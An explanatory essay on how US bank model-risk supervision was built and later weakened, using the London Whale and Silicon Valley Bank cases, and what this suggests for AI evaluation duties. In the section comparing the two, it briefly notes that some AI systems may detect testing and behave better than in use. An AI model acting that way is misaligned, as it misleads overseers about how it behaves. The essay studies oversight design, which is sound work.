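# Will AI oversight weaken over time, as US bank model-risk supervision did?

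## What bank model supervision is, and how to tell whether oversight has weakened

Bank model supervision is federal examiners' review of how US banks build, test and use the mathematical models behind their lending and trading. From 2011 the main guidance was a letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies mainly expected each model to be tested by people who were independent of its builders and had the standing to get it changed. In April 2026 the agencies replaced the letter with guidance that banks can depart from without criticism from supervisors.

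Lawmakers and AI companies have meanwhile adopted duties to test AI systems for dangers, based on much the same idea. The history of bank supervision shows how officials created such a duty and then cut it back, though people disagree about whether the cut was a loss.

### Models, model risk and validation

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into a numerical estimate. A credit score is the familiar case. It takes facts such as a borrower's debts and payment history and estimates how likely the borrower is to stop paying. Banks put that estimate into a standard formula, which Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, write as

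EL = PD × LGD × EAD

Here EL is the expected loss, PD the probability of default, LGD the share of the money lost in a default, and EAD the amount owed at the time. A $10,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss share has an expected loss of $80. If the true chance of default is 4%, the expected loss is $160, and the bank has underpriced every loan of that kind.

Trading desks rely on a different estimate called value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. A one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level means that losses should exceed $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. It doesn't show how large the losses on those days will be.

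Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. A mortgage model may be wrong because its builders had data only from years when house prices were rising. A credit score that works well for car loans may still mislead a bank that applies it to small businesses.

Validation means testing whether a model is soundly built and works as intended. Under the 2011 guidance, validators reviewed the model's design and the evidence for it, monitored the model in use, and compared its outputs with real outcomes. They often made this comparison by back-testing, which checks forecasts against outcomes from a period not used to build the model. For a trading model, this can mean counting the days when losses exceed a threshold. If the model implied two or three such days in a year and there were twelve, the model is too optimistic.

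The guidance also said that validators should generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it is found valid. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent party reviewed it critically. The Federal Reserve called this principle "effective challenge" and said it depended on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Nagaraj and Lee argue that review loses its value if any one of these is missing. That seems right, because a skilled reviewer whom managers can ignore will usually change little.

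### How US bank supervision works

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The OCC supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises bank holding companies and state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most of the remaining state-chartered banks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Bank Supervision* (2024) that each bank must have a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for many smaller banks. In September 2026, the agencies made more community banks eligible for the 18-month cycle. Dedicated teams examine each of the largest banks year-round, some of them from offices inside the bank.

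An examiner who finds a weakness can write it up as a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal demand that the bank fix it. Tahyar (2025), in testimony to the House of Representatives, called such findings "demands, not requests". If the bank is slow or does too little, the agency can move to an informal agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding, and then to a formal enforcement action, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine. Agencies do not always escalate. GAO reports that supervisors logged numerous concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank from 2018 onward but took no enforcement action before both banks failed in March 2023.

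The public sees very little of this. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) explains that examination ratings and MRAs are confidential. Formal enforcement actions are public, but for MRAs the OCC publishes only the share on each subject, not how many there are, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and Congressional Oversight*.

The grounds for an MRA narrowed in 2026. Since 2 November, the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) has allowed OCC and FDIC examiners to issue one only for an actual breach of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. Lesser weaknesses become "supervisory observations", which a bank may decline to act on. The Fed has a separate test, which the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised in May as requiring a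 fault to create a "significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances. The Fed issued a newer version of the document on 24 September.

Bank supervision relies on three kinds of text, which differ in how hard they are to undo: laws, regulations and supervisory guidance. Congress passes laws, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which empowers the agencies to order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice". Agencies write regulations under these laws, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments, and regulations bind banks much as a law does. The new MRA standard is a regulation: the agencies proposed it in October 2025, received 36 comments and published the final text in September 2026. Supervisory guidance describes what an agency regards as good practice and is not binding. Agency staff can issue or withdraw it by letter, as they did with the 2011 guidance.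 Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank faces no criticism for departing from the guidance itself, but examiners can act if poor control of models amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

### AI evaluation duties, and how far the comparison goes

An AI evaluation duty is an obligation, set by law or by a public commitment, to test an AI system for dangers or defects and to report or act on the result. For example, a law might require a developer to test, before releasing a new model, whether the model can effectively help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer would have to send the result to a government agency and withhold the model if it can. A company that publicly promises to do the same has also taken on an evaluation duty, but it can drop that duty much more easily.

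AI testing resembles bank model validation because the developer knows more about the system than any outsider and holds the records of how it was made. The developer also gains from a pass, which leads to release and revenue, just as a low risk estimate lets a trading desk take larger positions. And the developer can often choose the testers or pressure them, because employees worry about their careers and contractors about their next contract. Banks never fully solved this problem, and the Federal Reserve's 2026 text still mentions misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a conflict to manage.

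Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Cleveland Fed and the Federal Reserve Board, assess which bank model-risk tools carry over to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as make predictions. They think model inventories and design reviews transfer well, but effective challenge transfers only in part. Its AI counterpart is independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system misbehave. These outsiders need the same incentive and influence that bank validators need. The paper is preliminary and theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative, so it is better evidence of where the analogy is weak than of how weak it is.

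The comparison with banking is imperfect, first because the institutions differ. Banks have permanent examiners, and the government has money at stake. GAO estimates that the two bank failures in 2023 caused a net loss of $3.2 billion to the deposit insurance fund. AI developers have no comparable fund, and no US agency keeps permanent examiners inside them. Fewer people therefore have the ongoing job of making sure AI oversight duties stay in effect.

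AI risk is harder to measure than loan risk. A bank with 10,000 loans and a forecast default rate of 2% expects 200 defaults in a year, and if 300 occur, the model was clearly wrong. The worst AI harms are rare, and attackers change their methods, so past frequencies are a poor guide. Nagaraj and Lee write the probability of at least one harmful action over T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of harm at each step. If h is one in 10,000, a run of 1,000 steps carries a risk of about 9.5%, but a tester who tries a few hundred steps will probably see no harmful action. Some AI systems may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they would in use, a problem with no equivalent in banking. Capital reserves also can't make up for every harm, since nobody can recall a stolen dataset, for example.

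AI capabilities also change faster than bank models do. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, which is reasonable for a credit score that may be used for years. AI developers can release several models in that time, and a demanding test may become trivial within the year. The bank agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 guidance because such systems are "novel and rapidly evolving".

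### Rollback, drift and the five features

A duty can lose force through rollback or drift. Rollback is a formal change that narrows, delays, weakens or repeals the duty. Drift happens when the text stays the same but the duty loses effect because practice, enforcement or technology has changed. Drift is easier to miss because no formal change marks its date, and it can come before rollback. In October 2025 the Fed told its examiners to give less priority to procedural and documentation shortcomings. In February 2026 it began reviewing all outstanding safety-and-soundness MRAs (matters requiring attention), closing or downgrading those that did not fit the new approach. The 2011 guidance stayed in place unchanged until the agencies replaced it on 17 April. If any of the MRAs closed before then concerned model validation, the guidance had already drifted.

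Bank rules, AI laws and company promises can be compared by scoring each on five features: who is covered, what is tested, who does the testing, what a bad result triggers, and what happens to those who do not comply. Each feature scores 2 if the duty is strict on that point, 1 if it is partial or leaves much to the developer, and 0 if it requires nothing. The table scores a hypothetical state law before and after a hypothetical amendment.

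| Feature | Before | Score | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers spending over $100 million to train a model | 2 | Developers spending over $500 million | 1 |
| What is tested | Help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | 2 | The same | 2 |
| Who tests | An outside tester whom the state picks | 2 | The developer's own staff, from outside the team that built the model | 1 |
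| What a bad result triggers | No release until the developer fixes the fault | 2 | A report to the state; the developer decides on release | 1 |
| What happens to those who do not comply | Fines of up to $1 million a day | 2 | The same | 2 |

The total falls from 10 to 7, but the amendment weakens oversight much more than that. The fines remain, but a developer that finds a dangerous ability, reports it and releases the model anyway now complies in full. The scores are therefore worth reading one by one but not worth adding up.

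Drift can also change these scores. Suppose the legislature never amends the law, but within two years developers learn to train an equally dangerous model for $50 million. Coverage then drops from 2 to 1. A score therefore needs a date, and it should describe the duty in practice as well as on paper.

### Erosion or correction

A falling score means that a duty has shrunk, which may or may not leave anyone less safe. The change is erosion if it reduces protection against the same risk, and correction if it removes a cost that provided no protection. *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* (Perkins, 2020) notes that compliance costs and supervisory fees can reduce the supply of credit.

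British safety regulation requires risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing a risk until further reduction would cost out of proportion to the benefit. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to X-ray images of welds. It compares having an inspector examine every image, at £350 each, with having an AI model screen the images and refer only suspected serious defects to the inspector. If cracks are the only defect, screening is the better choice once more than 87.2% of the welds are sound. If the only defect is porosity (small gas pockets, whose failures cost less), the threshold is 82.4%. Dropping full inspection can therefore correct excessive inspection at one site but weaken oversight at another, depending on how common the faults are and how much they cost. The calculation assumes an inspector who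 never errs, which neither bank supervisors nor AI regulators have, and it still has to use a range of possible values for the cost of a failed weld.

Opponents of the new MRA standard argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The bank agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that supervisory experience did not support it. The agencies did not publish their own data on this. Silicon Valley Bank's failure has not settled the disagreement. The agencies cite the 2023 failures as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks, while GAO found that the Fed's lack of enforceable standards on governance and risk management may have contributed to delays in acting against the bank.

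The most direct evidence would be the dropped check's record. Removing the check looks like correction if validators or examiners rarely found a fault that mattered, or if managers rarely changed anything as a result. Removing it is erosion if it regularly caught faults that would have cost more than the checking, unless some other control now catches them. The Fed could also compare losses over time at banks whose findings it closed in 2026 with the weakness unfixed against losses at similar banks that had to fix the same weakness.

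That comparison would have to include a bad year. The Federal Reserve warned in 2011 that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in benign conditions, and it called validation an important check at such times. More than 99% of US banks were well capitalised at the end of 2025, so a few quiet years after the 2026 changes would not show whether oversight had weakened. The records that could show this sooner are mostly confidential, and unless the agencies publish them, outsiders will have to rely on the failures that become public.

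## How the independent validation requirement was built, 2000 to 2011

Until 2000, the OCC's advice on testing models was scattered across bulletins and the booklets of its examiners' handbook. On 30 May of that year, the OCC issued national banks a single bulletin on the subject, *Model Validation* (2000), about eight pages long. It contained most of the ideas in the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, but its wording was softer wherever independence would cost money.

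### The 2000 bulletin

The OCC wrote that it had seen several banks suffer from relying on wrong prices or exposure estimates, or from reading too much into a model's results. In many more cases, it wrote, banks had escaped large losses only by luck. It named no banks and gave no figures.

The bulletin divides a model into its inputs, its processing (the theory and the code) and the reports it produces for managers. Validators had three procedures for checking each part: an independent review of the logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of predictions with later events. For a model that estimates how many mortgage borrowers will repay early if interest rates fall, a validator would question the theory, run the model against a second one, and compare its projections with actual repayments. The OCC wanted this last comparison done monthly. If borrowers reacted more strongly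 than projected for several months in a row, the model had a systematic error.

Validators were to be "as independent as possible" from the people who built the model. As best practice, the independent unit recorded its tests and reasons for passing a model before the bank put the model into everyday use. Internal auditors then checked that no model had gone into use without the unit's formal approval. This in effect gave the unit a veto, at least at large banks. At small banks that could not afford an independent review, senior managers were to approve the models used for pricing or for compliance with risk limits.

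A veto over a model does little if developers can change the model afterwards. The OCC noted that a modest change in the assumed volatility of interest rates can sharply cut a bank's estimated exposure or raise the apparent value of a derivative, and that senior managers would probably not notice. Such a change can hide a trading loss or a breach of a risk limit. The OCC therefore expected banks to prevent developers and users from changing code without an independent party's approval. JPMorgan Chase's 2012 trading loss followed a model change that lowered the risk estimate.

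The same principles applied to models that banks bought from vendors. The OCC reported that banks that checked these models often found material processing errors. It said some bankers had the misconception that a commercial model needed no checking because it had "met the market test".

The OCC made large concessions, though. It required validation to be independent only "to the extent feasible". It accepted that validation could be costly, particularly for smaller banks, and let senior managers weigh the costs and benefits, though they are also responsible for the profits of the businesses that use the models. But it warned that managing risk with unvalidated models was "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice". Managers could therefore decide how much validation to do, but they took a legal risk if they did none.

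### Capital rules and the financial crisis

Capital rules had meanwhile given banks a new reason to want low risk estimates. From the late 1990s the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. The requirement was roughly three times the model's estimate, so a bank that lowered the estimate by $1 million needed about $3 million less capital.

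Basel II, the committee's next set of rules, extended the approach to loans. *Model Risk*, an OCC paper from before those rules took effect, describes them as making validation more important. Examiners would now bring to management's attention some weaknesses they might otherwise have thought immaterial. The US version of the rules was a binding regulation that explicitly required validation at the banks it covered. By 2011 the largest banks therefore had to validate the models behind their capital figures, while only guidance covered most other models.

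In the crisis of 2007 to 2009, losses on US mortgages and the securities built from them far exceeded what many banks' models had estimated. Neither the 2011 guidance nor its accompanying letters mention the crisis by name, though it is natural to read the guidance as a response. The Federal Reserve cited "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years". The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) referred to lessons accumulated over a decade. Both agencies said that banks were using models for more complex products and more ambitious purposes, and that the Basel rules had prompted some of this.

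Mark Levonian, the OCC's senior deputy comptroller for economics, came closest to diagnosing what had gone wrong, in a news release from the OCC (2011). He said many recent problems had come from misuse of models or weak internal governance, "just as most car accidents are the fault of the drivers, not the cars". That fits the main change from the 2000 advice on validation, which was the addition of rules on how banks build, use and govern models.

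The financial crisis probably made the agencies more willing to act, but much of the content of their 2011 guidance predates the crisis. The earlier OCC paper split validation into evidence that a model is well developed, ongoing verification, and analysis of outcomes, and the 2011 guidance has almost the same three elements. Because the agencies listed no failures or losses, readers can't tell from the guidance which problems they expected independent validation to prevent. That makes it harder to judge, fifteen years later, whether removing the requirement gave up any protection.

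### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and OCC's 21-page *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) applied to national banks, state banks in the Federal Reserve System and bank holding companies. The agencies expected less of a community bank that used a few simple models.

The definition of a model includes methods whose inputs are partly or wholly expert judgment, as long as the output is a number, such as a formula that turns loan officers' opinions into a risk score. The agencies also singled out spreadsheets that staff build themselves as especially prone to error. The broad definition meant that few risky tools would escape review, but also that banks had to find, list and test a very large number of tools.

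The agencies said that effective challenge depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they work apart from developers and when their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. To be competent, they need technical skill and knowledge of the business that uses the model. Their influence comes from explicit authority, rank and backing from senior managers. The agencies doubted that a model's users could challenge it effectively, because users rarely question a result that favours them. For example, a trader has little reason to question a model that makes a position look safe.

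The agencies wanted validators to have no stake in the result, and did not think it enough to separate them on paper from a model's builders and users. They wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes" and that separate reporting lines merely support it. An examiner could therefore fault a bank with a perfect organisation chart if its validators never got anything changed. The agencies suggested looking for evidence of influence in a pattern of cases where validation had led the bank to change a model or its use. This test is sensible but ambiguous, since a year without changes may mean that the models were good or that the validators were timid.

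**Authority to restrict or reject.** If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until it has fixed them, or should use it only under very tight constraints. If they are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use, and may grant temporary exceptions from the normal validation process, with deadlines for finishing the work. A bank that lacks the data to validate a new model may still use it, but has to tell the people who rely on the results and add other controls.

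The agencies called for banks to review each model at least annually, but not to revalidate it fully each time. In the yearly review, a bank checks whether the model is working and whether the existing validation is sufficient, and it may simply confirm earlier work. The agencies described full revalidation at "some fixed interval" only as generally good practice.

Validation has three elements. The first is a review of the model's design, in which validators question its assumptions and check how far its output moves when an input changes slightly. The second is monitoring the model in use, including how often staff override its output, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision. The third is outcomes analysis, which includes back-testing.

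Internal auditors check that validations happen on time, that the bank's list of models is complete, and that validators have the skill, standing and incentives to report faults. An auditor who has helped validate models may not assess the overall system.

The table scores both texts, as written, on the five features.

| Feature | 2000 bulletin | Score | 2011 guidance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
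| Who is covered | National banks | 1 | National banks and the banks and holding companies that the Fed supervises | 2 |
| What is tested | Models whose risk, in managers' view, justifies the cost | 1 | All models, in proportion to their importance, with a review at least once a year | 2 |
| Who tests | Staff or outsiders as independent of the builders as is feasible | 1 | Staff or outsiders who generally have no stake in the result | 1 |
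| What a bad result triggers | No approval for production, as best practice | 1 | Repair, restriction or rejection | 2 |
| What happens to those who do not comply | A possible finding of unsafe and unsound practice | 1 | No stated penalty; examiners may object | 1 |

Under both the 2000 and the 2011 guidance, the people who judge a bank's models are its own employees or outsiders it hires. The 2011 guidance omits the earlier explicit warning about unsafe and unsound practice, so its force depended on how examiners applied it. Banks later disputed whether they had to follow it.

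### A back-test worked through

Suppose a trading desk's model gives a daily loss limit that losses should exceed on 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, about a year, the desk should see 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 breaches on average. If the model is right and each day is independent of the others, the probability of exactly k breaches is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. For no breaches this gives 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four breaches are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. Together these five cases make up 89.2%, which leaves a 10.8% chance of five or more. The same sum carried up to nine breaches leaves about 0.025% for ten or more, or one chance in 4,000.

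A validator also needs to know how often a model that understates risk would produce the same count. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) gives these probabilities.

| Breaches in 250 days | Model is right (1% of days) | True rate is 2% | True rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 56.1% | 87.2% |
| 10 or more | 0.025% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

No single cut-off works well. A validator who rejected every model with five or more breaches would reject about one in nine sound models. Raising the cut-off to ten would let through 97% of the models that breach twice as often as they should. The committee therefore set two thresholds.

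With four breaches or fewer, the result alone gives no cause for action. With five to nine, the supervisor should generally raise the capital multiplier from 3 to between 3.4 and 3.85 unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The validator then has to explain each breach. An overseas office may have reported its positions wrongly, the code may contain an arithmetic error, the model may leave out a risk, or the bank may simply have had bad luck in the market. Repeating the test for each desk often helps to locate the fault.

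At ten breaches the validator should presume that the model is wrong. The multiplier rises to 4, and the bank has to start work on the model immediately. The committee allowed a rare exception for when one sudden, lasting change in markets causes many breaches. The current Basel rules, which the BIS (Bank for International Settlements) publishes, still have cut-offs of five and ten breaches. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should adjust or rebuild a model if outcomes are consistently beyond the bank's own thresholds, and control staff can restrict the model's use in the meantime.

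The calculation assumes that days are independent, but real losses tend to cluster in bad weeks, so the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to look for clusters of breaches as well as count them. Credit models are even harder to test. *Model Risk* explains that loan defaults are rare and arrive in batches, so a credit model can go years without a statistically powerful test. Its validators therefore have to rely much more on their judgment of the design, which a manager can dispute more easily than a count of breaches.

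### From guidance to profession

The guidance spread slowly beyond the largest banks. The OCC extended it to federal savings associations in January 2012. In June 2017, the FDIC became the third agency to formally adopt it. Its *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017) applied the guidance to the banks it supervised, generally those with at least $1 billion in assets. The FDIC wanted consistent expectations across agencies and noted that many of its banks had come to rely more on models. *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz, 2017) reported that the FDIC had already been applying the guidance to its larger and more complex banks for some time.

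In August 2021 the OCC published a manual for its examiners, *Model Risk Management* (2021). It has more than 100 pages, about half of them examination procedures and a questionnaire on internal controls. It describes three lines of defence, which are the business units that own the models, the independent risk staff who validate them, and internal audit. If one person is in charge of both developers and validators, the manual suggests sending disagreements between the two groups to a committee and not letting that person vote. It also says that some AI may count as a model, and that a bank should control AI according to its risk whether or not it counts as one. The OCC withdrew the manual in April 2026 along with the 2011 guidance.

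Validation became a job at banks, with its own teams, software and staff shortages. There seems to be no public industry-wide count of validators, so the evidence comes from surveys with different samples. American Banker's *Talent gap poses challenge as banks seek to validate their models* describes a poll of 62 banks by the Risk Management Association (RMA), a trade body, about ten years after the guidance. Some had as many as 800 models, and more than seven in ten respondents called a shortage of talent a challenge. *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) found a median of two developers for every validator. The RMA's 2024 survey of 100 senior risk officers found an average inventory of 175 models, though the biggest banks raise that average.

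McKinsey's *The evolution of model risk management* reports that model inventories at large institutions grew by 10 to 25% a year, a rate that doubles an inventory in about three to seven years. One global bank's budget for models rose from €7 million to €51 million in four years. Some of the growth may reflect better record-keeping, and McKinsey notes that banks have no common standard for what counts as a model, so their totals are hard to compare. McKinsey also sells advice on cutting these costs.

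The number of validators does not seem to have grown as fast as the number of models they had to cover. McKinsey's *Scaling analytics across financial services* reports that US banks' model inventories had grown by about 31% since 2021, while the RMA found about as many validation staff in 2022 as in 2021. This is weak evidence, because the samples and periods don't match. Supervisors added to the strain with their stress tests, which estimate banks' losses in a severe recession. *Model validators squeezed by stress test deadlines*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the tests' strict timetable was keeping banks from properly validating the models they used for them.

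If validators had less time for each model, the requirement had begun to weaken in practice. Banks could offset this by concentrating on their most important models, as the guidance allowed, and banks that did this well may have lost little protection. Still, the staff shortage lasted. ProSight's *Professionals Assess Practice Under SR 11-7* describes a 2026 survey in which banks of every size said they lacked the model-risk staff they needed.

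## Two bank failures of model control while the 2011 guidance stood

Less than ten months after regulators issued the 2011 guidance, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, began using a risk model that halved the reported risk of one of its trading offices. An independent group inside the bank had approved the model. By the end of 2012, the office had lost about $6.2 billion. A decade later, Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption in a model that was showing too much risk, and failed within a year. The guidance applied to both banks, so the two cases can be used to judge how well it worked while its text was intact.

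### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Their positions grew so large that traders elsewhere nicknamed one of the London traders the "London Whale". A task force of the bank's managers reported on the losses from these trades in January 2013, and the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March. The task force was judging its own employer, and JPMorgan Chase acknowledged in a notice to investors, *Form 8-K* (2013), that regulators might see the facts differently.

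In 2011 the office's staff believed their value-at-risk model overstated their risk. An analyst who had never built such a model designed a replacement. He reported to a trader and did not get all the help he asked for. In November he submitted the design to the bank's Model Review Group, which was independent of the office.

In mid-January 2012, before the group had finished, the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank did so in anticipation of the new model. Staff had already estimated that the model would cut the office's value-at-risk by 44%. The trader urged the analyst to keep up the pressure on the reviewers.

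The reviewers did see a serious weakness in the model, which staff ran by copying data by hand between spreadsheets. The reviewers called this process "error prone", CFO magazine reported, and asked the office to automate it, but they let the office use the model in the meantime. They also required only limited back-testing. The group approved the model on 30 January, and the office's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. The task force later found some evidence that the group had hurried because of the pressure, and thought this might have made it more willing to overlook the flaws.

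The office never finished the automation. In the first three months of 2012, its credit derivatives grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value.

The worst spreadsheet error the bank found was an arithmetic mistake in measuring how far a rate had moved. The model was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended answer is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10/210, or 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the formula halved every change it was used to measure. *Spreadsheet Snags* (Treasury & Risk, 2013) called spreadsheet errors a very common problem.

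The task force could not establish how much this error contributed to the 50% fall in reported risk. It also could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet, so the reviewers may have approved a version without it. That would still be a failure of control, because a spreadsheet that staff fill in by hand makes it easy to make the unapproved changes that the OCC had warned about in 2000.

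A second error had little effect on the numbers but helped expose the first. The office was running its pricing software with a setting the reviewers had not approved. A reviewer noticed this in the spring, looked at the model more closely and found further faults. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

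Keeping the old model might not have prevented the losses. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels, on several measures, in the first four months of 2012. Managers let the trading continue or changed the limits, and they might have treated a correct value-at-risk figure the same way. But a correct figure would have kept the breach visible to the bank's most senior managers, who had been told in January that a better model was about to resolve it.

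The table scores the review on the three conditions for effective challenge, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong).

| Condition | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The reviewers worked outside the trading office, but managers above them wanted the model approved quickly | 1 |
| Competence | The reviewers spotted the danger of manual spreadsheets but required little back-testing | 1 |
| Influence | The office used the model without ever finishing the repair the reviewers had asked for | 0 |

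The zero refers to the group's influence in practice. On paper, the group could have refused approval, which was all the authority the 2011 guidance asked for. According to CFO's summary of the task force report, some risk managers inside the trading office did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders.

Bank examiners did little to make up for this. From late January through March 2012, the bank failed to send the OCC, the office's main supervisor, required monthly reports on the office, and the OCC did not ask for them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had identified risks in the office's trading years earlier and planned examinations for 2008 and 2010. It did not discuss those risks with the OCC, according to a 2014 report by the Fed's inspector general quoted by the research site beSpacific.

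JPMorgan agreed to consent orders with both agencies in January 2013 and paid about $920 million in fines to US and British regulators that September. The board cut chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012 from $23 million to $11.5 million.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. Whether that endangers the bank depends partly on how long depositors leave their money in accounts that pay little interest, which the bank has to estimate.

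A simplified example shows how much the estimate matters. A bank has $100 million of bonds and $90 million of deposits, so its equity is $10 million. Its bonds lose about 5% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, so a two-point rise costs it about $10 million. The rise also makes cheap deposits more valuable to the bank, because replacing them would cost more. If the bank assumes that the deposits behave like a one-year loan, the gain is about 90 × 1 × 2%, or $1.8 million, and equity falls by $8.2 million. If it assumes three years, the gain is $5.4 million and equity falls by $4.6 million. Changing the assumption from one year to three reduces the measured loss by 44%, even though the bank's bonds and deposits are the same.

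Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022. Its model had repeatedly shown interest-rate risk above the bank's own limits. The bank then assumed that its deposits would stay longer, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis, which lowered the measured risk. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure called the change poorly supported. The bank had grown very fast, so it had little history for predicting how its new depositors would behave, and rising rates give depositors a reason to leave sooner. The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it if rates kept rising.

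The assumption proved badly wrong. Start-ups drew down their deposits in 2022 as new investment dried up. On 9 March 2023, the day after the bank announced a loss on bonds it had sold, customers withdrew about $42 billion and requested roughly $100 billion more for the next day. State regulators closed the bank on 10 March. No reasonable deposit model would have predicted a run that fast, but the results under the old assumption had already shown that the bank could not absorb a large rise in rates, the weakness that set off the run.

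The Fed's examiners knew about much of this. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, they noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding on it until November 2022, about seven months after the model change. They were planning to lower the bank's rating for this risk when the bank failed. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for its peers, according to the California Credit Union League's summary of the review. The count suggests that the examiners were much better at finding faults than at getting the bank to fix them.

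Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wrote that a shift in supervisory policy had "impeded effective supervision by reducing standards", among other effects, in a cover letter quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. He also blamed the lighter requirements that followed a 2018 banking law. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* rejected the claim about lighter requirements and blamed inflation and the Fed's own rate increases. The Fed conceded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", in a passage quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

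Much less is public about the bank's validators than about JPMorgan's, so the case is better evidence about managers and examiners than about validation. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, starting in the month of the model change, so anyone who objected would have had no senior risk executive to go to.

In both cases, a model showed that a bank had exceeded its limit, and the bank soon changed the model in a way that removed the breach. Such a change can be justified, since limits can be too tight and old models too cautious. But it deserves a stricter review than a routine update, because everyone who wants to keep the position also wants the new model approved.

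### Studies of whether banks shade their models

Two scandals can't show how common this is. Three groups of economists have looked for the same behaviour across many banks.

Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), studied the trading models of 18 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2012. They counted breaches, the days when a bank's trading losses exceeded its own value-at-risk figure. A fall in a bank's equity of one standard deviation (a typical-sized change) was followed by about 1.3 more breaches in the next quarter. A correct 99% model should produce only about 0.6 breaches a quarter. The underreporting was worst when the financial system was under stress. The study's main weakness is that equity falls at the same time as markets become volatile, when even a model honestly fitted to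 calmer months would produce more breaches. The economists adjusted for market volatility, but with 18 banks they could not remove the problem entirely.

Matthew Plosser and João Santos made a cleaner comparison in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014). Several US banks often share one large corporate loan, and each makes its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default, so differences between the estimates can't come from differences in the borrower. Banks with less capital gave systematically lower estimates. Across a portfolio the gap was up to one percentage point, enough to raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third, for instance from 9% to 12%.

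Of the three studies, this one is the most relevant to the 2011 guidance because it covers large US banks around the time the guidance was introduced. But US banks were then in a trial period, in which they reported model-based capital figures to supervisors but were not bound by them. The bias might have grown once capital requirements depended on the figures, or shrunk as supervisors examined them more closely. The study also covers only large shared loans, and banks may estimate the risk of small loans more carefully or less carefully.

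The largest body of data comes from Germany. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual loans from the period when German banks began to set capital with their own models. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the economists could compare loans under the two systems at the same time. In the working-paper version, they found that the models used for regulation underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

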